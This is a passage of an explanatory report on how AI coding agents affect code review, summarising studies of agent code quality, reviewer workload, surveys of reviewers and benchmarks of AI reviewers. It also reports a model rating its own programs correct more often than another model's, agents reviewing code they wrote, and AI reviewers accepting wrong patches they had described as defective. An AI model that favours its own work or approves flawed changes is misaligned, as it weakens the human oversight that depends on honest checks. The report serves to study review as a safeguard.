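About 16% of the pull requests added at least one SonarQube finding. Of the 1,190 findings, SonarQube classed 1,059 as code smells, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain. It classed only 48 as bugs, but gave most of these its highest severity rating. The most common bug, with 23 cases, was a call to a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The findings were very unevenly spread, with 233 coming from a single pull request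 by the agent Cursor.

A smaller analysis of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, had a similar result. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) ran the linter Pylint on 239 merged changes by AI agents, and more than half of those changes introduced new warnings.

These studies show that projects merge agent code with faults a free tool could have flagged, but not that reviewers overlooked those faults, since a maintainer may knowingly accept repeated text to get a bug fixed. Neither study gives the rate of such faults in comparable changes by people. The studies also reveal little about conceptual errors, since neither tool would probably flag the shop's 30-day version of "last month".

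Developers' later changes to the code are a more direct sign of trouble, because they reflect how the program behaved in use. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched set from people, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reverted (undid) 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for those from people. Kraishan found that quality differed between agents, so the Codex figure does not apply to agents in general.

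*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that merged pull requests had added to 215 projects. Developers did not modify agents' lines sooner than people's, and they modified both for similar reasons. Whether agents' code lasted longer than people's depended on the agent, the merge date and the method of comparison.

This is reasonably good news about the faults that developers discover. If reviewers had been letting through far more serious errors in agents' code than in people's, and the errors had soon become obvious, developers would probably have reverted or rewritten more of the agents' code. But if the shop merged the 30-day version without revision and didn't change it for a year, it would count as a success on all of these measures, even though the customer in Tokyo would have had twelve wrong totals.

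## What does the volume of agent code do to reviewers?

For a long time, code review kept up with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and the team learned how its system fitted together in the process. Osmani (2026) calls this a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it. A team can let changes wait, move people from coding to review, or read each change less carefully, and company records contain examples of all three.

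### How much more there is to review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines of code per change rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute over 80% of that growth to agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

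If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). They may not, because the figure for lines covers only changes that a person merged, and the paper doesn't state the same limit for the number of changes. Suppose the additional 51% of changes were only as long as the average change a year earlier, and the rest were 2.059 times as long. Each developer would then produce about 2.6 times as many lines. Some of these lines don't need a human reviewer, since Meta lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes.

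In popular Python projects on GitHub, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests by Claude and Devin changed significantly more lines on average than those by people. For the other agents studied, the difference was negligible or not statistically significant. They suggest that developers may give Claude and Devin broader tasks. The size of a change therefore depends partly on what people ask for, and an increase as large as Meta's is not inevitable.

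### Review and output at 655 firms

The largest study of the effect on review is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). Its data, which include GitHub activity, calendar events and Jira issues, come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms track the work of their engineering teams. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the version of 14 November, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

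Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of agents by measuring how much a firm changes after adopting them and subtracting the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. If a firm goes from 100 pull requests a month to 150 after adoption, while firms without agents go from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 40 additional pull requests a month. Simply comparing firms with and without agents would be misleading, because firms that adopt agents may already be growing faster.

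This method works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the assumption is plausible because legal approval, security checks and small trials delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. It would fail if many firms adopted agents as part of a wider push for speed, because the estimated effect of agents would then include the effects of the whole push.

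The November estimates for firms that adopted agents are as follows.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
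| Jira issues resolved | +13.7% |

The last row, issues resolved, measures output. Firms resolve an issue when the finished work goes into use, so code still waiting for review doesn't count. Output rose much less than the number of pull requests, and firms resolved about 16% fewer issues per pull request than before. The 13.7% rise in output is only borderline statistically significant. An August version of the paper, with 718 firms and data to March 2026, estimated a 23% rise in pull requests and found no significant rise in output.

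Woodruff attributes the gap between code and output to reviewers who catch bad changes and send them back. The August version gives this some support, because a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. But the gap isn't a count of errors caught, since some of the additional changes may still have been in the queue and developers may have split the same work into more pull requests.

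Review labour and lines of code rose by almost the same amount, so reviewers seem to have put about as much work into each line as before. The longer review times are consistent with this, because a change can spend days under review while the reviewer works on something else or waits for a reply. Most of the firms (79.1%) had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Two days before his summary, Woodruff published an essay claiming that most teams respond to more code by approving it without much scrutiny, and that teams using AI ship code that breaks more often. He withdrew both claims after reading the paper, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer. He still cautions that firms that pay to analyse their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor measure of serious failures.

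Chen and Stratton also used a model to project output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output would rise by 57.8% and then level off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output would rise by 341.4%. Woodruff expects projections like these to put managers under pressure to shorten review. They could do so by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them automatically.

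### A company where people reviewed less

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software firm that relied much more on automation. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

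The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The matching figure for Meta counts lines, not pull requests. The number of reviewers rose by half, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
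|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The total number of changes grew so much that, on these figures, the number with a written human review still rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The doubled load per reviewer includes changes that nobody reviewed. Counting only changes that a person reviewed, the load rose by about 60%.

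Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful review, but it would be surprising if reviewers had read so many more changes just as closely and found no more to comment on.

Reviewers did engage with AI-written changes. The researchers compared changes the company had labelled AI-written with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target came in, the AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision.

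The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

The amount of additional code is one likely reason that reviewers at this company commented on a smaller share of changes while those at the 655 firms commented more. A team can probably review a third more pull requests by moving some people from coding to review, but not three times as many. The target may also have contributed, because it rewarded merged pull requests but not careful review. Neither study tested these explanations. The company also had many new projects and no spending limits on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an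 upper bound rather than an industry average.

### What reviewers report

Company records show how long a review took, but not whether the reviewer understood the change or was too tired to read it properly. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers at a large software company about both. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

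They first interviewed 24 developers. Most were among the most active reviewers in two large repositories, so they had seen the problem at its worst. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, the researchers also emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly selected people who had recently commented on the company's development platform. They received 2,590 usable responses (9%), and 1,806 people finished the survey.

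Each person saw only some of the questions. Only people who had worked as developers before AI-written code became common could compare the two periods, and about 240 to 320 of them answered each comparison question. The first column of figures below shows the share of respondents who had each experience at least half the time. The other two show the shares who had it more often and less often than before.

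| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| They spent extra time on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
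| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Subtly incorrect code includes the conceptual errors hardest to find. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how nearly everyone views their email. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. Interviewees said such changes may pass tests, and that recognising the harm takes knowledge of the product.

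More reviewers met authors who could not explain a change, but those who said missing context had become rarer far outnumbered those who said it had become more common. Agents may explain both results, because they can write a description for an author who hasn't read the code. Some interviewees said these descriptions often left out why the change was needed. Respondents weren't simply blaming AI for everything, since they also reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer authors who failed to address their comments.

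Reviewers described fatigue. Of the 322 people who answered these questions, 56% found review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed. 53% had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." Another complained that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

AI review did not seem to make the volume easier to handle. People who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up (a correlation of 0.16), and neither using it more often nor seeing more AI-written comments from others was associated with less difficulty. People with long queues have more reason to try AI review, so the correlation doesn't show that it makes matters worse. One interviewee had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill his whole working day.

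Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Both results could be true if the number of changes grew faster than the time saved on each one. The survey can't confirm this, and it didn't measure how many errors anyone found.

The exact percentages may not be reliable, because all of the respondents worked for one company where AI tools were widely available, and more than nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. People with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to take part. The comparisons also rely on respondents' memories of how review used to be. The reports of larger changes agree with the records at Meta and at the company He and colleagues studied, but no similar record exists for subtly incorrect code, so the rise in the table may partly reflect greater suspicion.

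*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar concerns at other companies, based on a smaller industry survey by LeadDev. The survey included 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In addition, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which has a commercial interest in these findings, sponsored the survey.

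### Who does the additional work?

An agent saves its user time but can give a colleague more work. Suppose a developer used to spend two hours on a change that a colleague reviewed in 30 minutes. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes, and the colleague needs 45 because nobody can explain the reasoning behind the change. Together they still save an hour and a half. But if the developer now submits four such changes, the developer spends an hour on them and the colleague spends three hours reviewing them.

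One interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study described trying to coach an agent by giving comments to its user, who passed them on. The agent never got the change right. He thought this arrangement left "zero responsibility on the authors".

Many developers check their agents' work before anyone else sees it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites data from SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions, in which only 44% of agents' code ended up in commits and users objected to or corrected the agent in 44% of their turns. The paper warns that counts of generated lines therefore exaggerate how much useful work gets done. They also exaggerate how much code colleagues have to review, though the developer still has to spend time rejecting the code that isn't committed.

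Much of the remaining work goes to experienced staff. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Firms can't quickly hire more of them because new employees need time to learn the system. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed said their company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after AI-written changes caused outages. A paper by He et al. cites separate research which found that AI-assisted output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

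Senior reviewers can also no longer rely on an author's track record to decide which changes to read less closely. One interviewee at the software company now reviews every change as closely as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author wrote or checked. At the company with the doubling target, managers had the largest proportional increase in pull requests after adopting AI, about 86%. He et al. think this is because AI lets managers who had shipped little code contribute more.

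People who review the most code may have a different experience from other reviewers. Newman and colleagues' interviewees complained that code authors repeated mistakes and ignored review comments, while the survey respondents said both had become less common. The researchers suggest the interviewees' heavy review loads may explain part of the difference. Some interviewees also worked on older code, where AI tools more often follow outdated patterns.

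Open-source maintainers have less control over what they receive, because anyone can submit a change to a public project. In January 2026, Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. He said AI tools had written many of the recent ones. Some were formally correct, but most misunderstood the code base or lacked context, and the people who submitted them rarely stayed to discuss them.

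Ruiz was partly responsible for the problem because he had used an AI tool to turn rough notes into issues, some of which were badly conceived. Contributors then gave the issues to their own agents, which could produce a tidy solution to a problem that the project didn't have. A reviewer who checked such a change against its issue would have found that they matched.

Closing a project to outsiders protects its maintainers' time, but it also turns away useful work and people who might have become maintainers. Osmani instead has agents sort through batches of incoming pull requests to his own open-source projects. He says this has changed how he spends his time, but he doesn't claim it removes the need for his judgement.

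### Do reviewers lose skill when they stop writing code?

Programmers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it. That skill seemed to matter in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where advanced programmers repaired far more of the silent defects than beginners did. If agents do most of the writing, experienced reviewers could lose some of this skill, and new ones might never acquire it.

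Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026, tested part of this concern. The researchers asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to finding errors in someone else's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it do the work. But they chose how to use it, so the explanations may not have caused the higher scores.

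The experiment is good evidence that people can learn less about an unfamiliar library when AI helps them use it. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks and weren't followed over time, so the experiment can't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. They used a chat assistant rather than an agent that submits finished changes, and they didn't review any pull requests. Someone who understands a library less well will probably miss more errors in code that uses it, but the experiment did not measure this.

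Reviewers can also learn from the code they read, but the evidence on how agents affect this is mixed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 50% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. Asked whether their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed. One interviewee described himself as "just a pass through back to these LLMs". But respondents were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code base, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

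Other research is divided too. He and colleagues cite work suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its output. They also cite a study in which AI assistants weakened developers' understanding of their own code. But in a controlled experiment they cite, developers who took over code written with AI help had no more trouble changing it than those given code written without it.

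The effect on people who have never worked without AI may matter most for future review, and it is the hardest to study now. In Newman and colleagues' survey, only 209 respondents (8%) began reviewing code after AI-written changes became common.

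## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting tired, and most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study already use one. But an AI reviewer adds to what people catch only if it finds errors they would have missed, and it won't save them work if it raises too many false alarms.

### Finding known bugs

The most detailed evidence comes from CRBugBench, a collection of code changes with known bugs that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. In half of its 1,000 public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, someone reported a problem after the merge, and a later pull request fixed the bug.

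To find which change had introduced each bug discovered after the merge, the researchers used a standard method called SZZ, much as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did. They traced the repaired lines back to earlier commits and selected the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines. SZZ can pick the wrong change, for example if a developer reorganised the faulty lines after the bug was introduced, so the researchers used a language model to discard such cases. They then checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid.

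In each task, the AI reviewer receives the project as it stood at the time and the proposed change, with its title and description. It can read other files and run code, and its instructions don't reveal that the change contains a bug. It then lists its findings, most severe first. Three language models decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five findings. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered after the merge. Its success on the later bugs is good evidence that AI reviewers can catch what people miss, because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did. However, some of the changes may have had little or no human review, so people may not have looked for all of these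 bugs.

The best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bug is the first finding | 36% | 42% |
| Known bug is among the first five findings | 48% | 72% |
| Findings per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |

Opus 5 was only a little better at putting the known bug first. Most of its advantage came from listing more findings, which gave it more chances to include the bug. A developer using Opus 5 would have about six findings to check per change. The benchmark doesn't include a false alarm rate, so it's unclear how many of those findings would be worth the time.

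### Bugs that are not visible in the diff

Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. The same AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on these than on the public tasks. A language model classified 46.1% of the bugs in the public tasks as visible from the diff alone, compared with 22.8% of those in the company's.

Yang and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to detect bugs that were visible in the diff. After adjusting for the size of the change, the severity of the bug and other factors, the odds of detection (the chance that a reviewer finds a bug divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 2.6 times as high for these bugs. For example, a reviewer that finds half of the bugs that aren't visible in the diff would find about 72% of otherwise similar bugs that are.

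Visibility accounted for only about a fifth of the gap between the public and private tasks. The researchers suggest that the private code also requires more knowledge of the company's field, which models cannot have learned in training. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes in training, which would inflate the public results.

When the AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug and 80.2% commented on it, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The models read and searched far more than they tested, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A coding agent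 that misunderstands a task could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, because the agent writes its own comments and description.

An AI reviewing version three of the online shop's function could look up the time zones in the repository. But if nobody has written down the billing rule, it could at best ask what "last month" means.

### Why the human score of 50% is not a detection rate

Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs in the public tasks, compared with 71.9% for the best AI reviewer and 82.1% for both together. The human figure is 50% because they chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that were found only after the merge. With 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second, it would have been 90%.

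The combined figure has the same limitation. It is the sum of the 500 bugs that people caught before the merge and the 321 (64.2%) that Opus 5 found among the other 500, or 821 out of 1,000. If people had caught 100 bugs before the merge and missed 900, the same calculation would give about 68%. The researchers say that bugs from before and after the merge were about equally common in their data. But that balance depends partly on how they filtered the data, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

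The study also found that people were relatively better at catching bugs that make code hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were relatively better at catching severe bugs and those that make a program unreliable. This pattern is plausible, but part of it may come from how bugs enter the data. After code is merged, users are more likely to report serious bugs than minor ones, so serious bugs are probably overrepresented among those counted as human misses.

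### Can an AI reviewer decide what to merge?

A team that lets an AI reviewer approve changes needs to know how often the reviewer is right. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested this on their 90 Django patches, all of which had passed the original benchmark's tests. After rechecking the labels, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from most to least expensive) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They could read the request and the code and run tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

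| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: wrong patches accepted | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet: wrong patches accepted | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku: wrong patches accepted | 78% | 64% | 51% |
| Opus: correct patches rejected | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet: correct patches rejected | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Haiku: correct patches rejected | 6% | 20% | 11% |

Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. More effort generally helped, though Opus gained little beyond the medium setting. At low effort, Opus sometimes gave a verdict with no recorded reasoning, and those verdicts were all approvals.

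Shen develops Trust My Bot, software that has an AI reviewer check every change, and another of the three authors is also affiliated with it. They therefore have a commercial interest in AI review, although their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to promote it. They registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

The effect on a project depends on what fraction of incoming patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues use 16.7%, the share of test-passing Django patches that the stronger SWE-ABS tests reject. At that rate, Opus at high effort would sort 1,000 patches roughly as follows.

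| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Correct patches | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

Of the 861 accepted patches, 76 (8.8%) would still be wrong. The reviewer would roughly halve the share of wrong patches for about 12 cents per review. About a third of its rejections would be mistaken, so someone would have to recheck the rejected patches.

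These figures depend on the labels, which are in doubt for the 32 patches labelled wrong whose requests may not require the tested behaviour. Opus at high effort accepted 17 of those 32 and 8 of the other 23 (35%). For only six patches did a model judge that the request clearly required the tested behaviour, and Opus accepted one of them. Six patches are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest Opus does better when the request states the requirement.

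Opus at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches, but its comments on 14 of them described the defect that made the patch wrong. It also described the defect in 22 of the 30 patches it rejected, so it identified the fault in 36 of the 55 (65%). Claude models classified the comments, and no person checked their classifications. If they are roughly right, a developer who reads the comments could catch errors that a system acting only on the verdict would merge. For example, an AI reviewer might approve version three while noting that it counts 30 days, and someone who knew how the shop bills would recognise the problem.

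### When the author and the reviewer share a misunderstanding

An AI reviewer may misunderstand a task in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. If a model takes "last month" to mean 30 days when it writes the code, a second copy may well read the phrase the same way when it reviews the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family are "two samples from the same prior", meaning they start from the same learned assumptions. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has nothing to check the code against except the code itself.

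Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 40%, and the second reviewer will catch nothing new. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between.

Research on other tasks gives some reason for concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to judge its own programs correct than another model's.

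Two models from the same family often accepted the same wrong patches when reviewing the set that Shen and colleagues used. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They had 21 of these in common, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 13. The models may share a misunderstanding, but it is also possible that some patches are difficult for any reviewer or are not really wrong. Repeating a review with the same model helped even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20.

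Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared AI reviewers from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code samples, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. Song measured overlap as the number of errors found by both reviews divided by the number found by at least one. The overlap was 52% to 62% for two reviews by the same model and 37% to 46% for two reviews by models from different companies.

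One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The two companies' models also tended to miss the same errors. Both reviews in the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, when about 54 would be expected if their misses were independent.

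Song's evidence has several weaknesses. A program that partly compares keywords decided which errors each review had found, and it may have undercounted Claude's findings because the samples were in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English. The number of errors Claude found also varied between runs, from 29 to 56. On the code samples alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines detection with false alarms, so the advantage of a different model may not extend to code.

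In CRBugBench, a larger test on code, mixing models made no clear difference. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs within five findings. The figure rose to about 61% when GPT-5.6 Sol merged three of its own reviews into one list, and to about 60% when it merged reviews by three different models, one of them from Anthropic. Merging reviews costs more than three times as much as a single review. Yang and colleagues got a larger improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol by asking it for a more comprehensive list, at almost no extra cost.

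In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers resemble one another much more than human reviewers do. They had 45 scientists assess criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Reviews by models from three companies overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. But no human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, so adding one AI reviewer to a group of people added new points. A second or third AI reviewer would probably add less. The three models also worked from the same instructions, which may have made their reviews more alike.

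Giving a reviewer different information may matter more than choosing a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which models from different families voted on risky proposals. When they all read the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of the proposals, while a check that used independent sources approved 22.9%. The paper's own comparison, in which two model families each found faults in a single commit that the other missed, is much weaker evidence because two runs of one model might have differed just as much.

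A model from another company might question the 30 days in version three because it happens to interpret "last month" differently. Access to the shop's billing policy would give the same model a much better reason to question them.

### What AI reviews do to human reviewers

Reading an AI review before making a decision can change where a person looks. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of programs between 75 and 528 lines long, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues, from duplicated code to faulty logic.

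In a third of the reviews, the developers worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT using GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared these complete reviews themselves but told the developers that an AI had generated them.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without help. The assisted developers reported more issues overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

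The AI reviews seem to have replaced some of the developers' own searching. Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 and tended to stay near the lines it had mentioned. If they had searched as well as they did without help and added ChatGPT's findings, they would have reported roughly 70% of the planted issues, assuming the two sets of findings were independent. This is another reason to doubt CRBugBench's figure of 82.1% for people and AI together, which assumes that people with an AI review would still find everything they found without one.

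Developers who received the complete reviews usually reported all of the planted issues, so people who start from a very good AI review may catch much more. They took as long as developers without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But they had little reason to look beyond the review, and the experiment can't show what they would have done if the AI had missed a serious error.

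An experiment at OpenAI had a more favourable result. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code, and reported the work in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors then rated several criticisms of the altered code, and the training rewarded CriticGPT for writing the kind they preferred.

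CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those working without help, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They did report fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT, because they could delete comments they thought were wrong.

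In both experiments, people mostly kept or removed the AI's comments and added fewer of their own, which can explain why the results differed. Starting from CriticGPT's comments raised detection because CriticGPT was better than the contractors, while ChatGPT's reviews in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues did not raise it because they were no better than the developers' work.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, though most of these answers weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second person gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without its help, a second person rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that low. The first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so the two percentages don't directly compare people with and without its help.

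McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code, and CriticGPT could not explore a repository. They note that the contractors sometimes did not know a particular library well enough. Both experiments are two years old, and current AI reviewers find far more bugs. If developers still rely on the AI's comments this heavily, they should now catch more errors than they would without help, but they may also overlook most of what the AI misses.

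One company's experience also suggests that AI review doesn't necessarily save time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,335 pull requests from three projects at the appliance maker Beko, which had introduced a reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, and most of those surveyed noticed a minor improvement in code quality. Yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The change differed between projects, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In Newman and colleagues' more recent survey at a large software company, people who used AI to review code also found the volume no easier to handle.

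### How developers respond to AI comments

Developers act on many of the comments AI reviewers make. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

These rates don't show which agent is the most accurate. Almost nine in ten of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with fewer than two in ten from Copilot. Many of Copilot's comments were about documentation or a different way of writing the code, and developers can often accept such suggestions without much investigation. Comments that included a ready-made change had a 75.5% chance of being useful by the study's measure, compared with 64.6% for those without one. The difference may partly reflect how easy it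 is to accept a change with one click.

A comment counted as resolved if somebody marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub, whether or not it had identified a real problem. Some unresolved comments were right, too. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers had accepted the AI's point in 114 of them, explained that the code was intentional in 112, and said that the AI was mistaken in 67. Developers had replied to only about 7% of all unresolved comments, so these reasons may not apply to the rest.

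The replies about intentional code show that AI reviewers also lack information about what a project's developers intend. One agent reported that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that the delay was intentional. Experienced project members wrote 81 of the 112 replies about intentional code.

A resolution rate also leaves out every error the AI reviewer fails to mention. Suppose its only comment on version three asked for a line of documentation. The developer would add the line and resolve the comment, giving the reviewer a perfect score on a change that still charges the wrong month. If the reviewer instead asked whether 30 days was correct, a developer who had never seen the billing policy might reply that the 30 days was intentional and leave the comment unresolved.

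## Which working practices help people find these errors?

When an AI reviewer flags the 30 days and a developer replies that they are intentional, the error goes uncaught because neither has the billing policy. A team can supply such information before the agent writes any code, when the author submits the change, or during review. It can also send risky changes to people who already know the rules. Researchers have tested few of these practices on conceptual errors, so much of the evidence for them comes from surveys, small experiments and companies' accounts of their own work.

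### Writing down the intention before coding

It is easiest to correct a misunderstanding of "last month" before any code exists. The shop's manager could send a worked example with the request:

```
Given a customer in Tokyo who paid
    $100 at 8 a.m. on 1 February,
    $40 at noon on 20 February and
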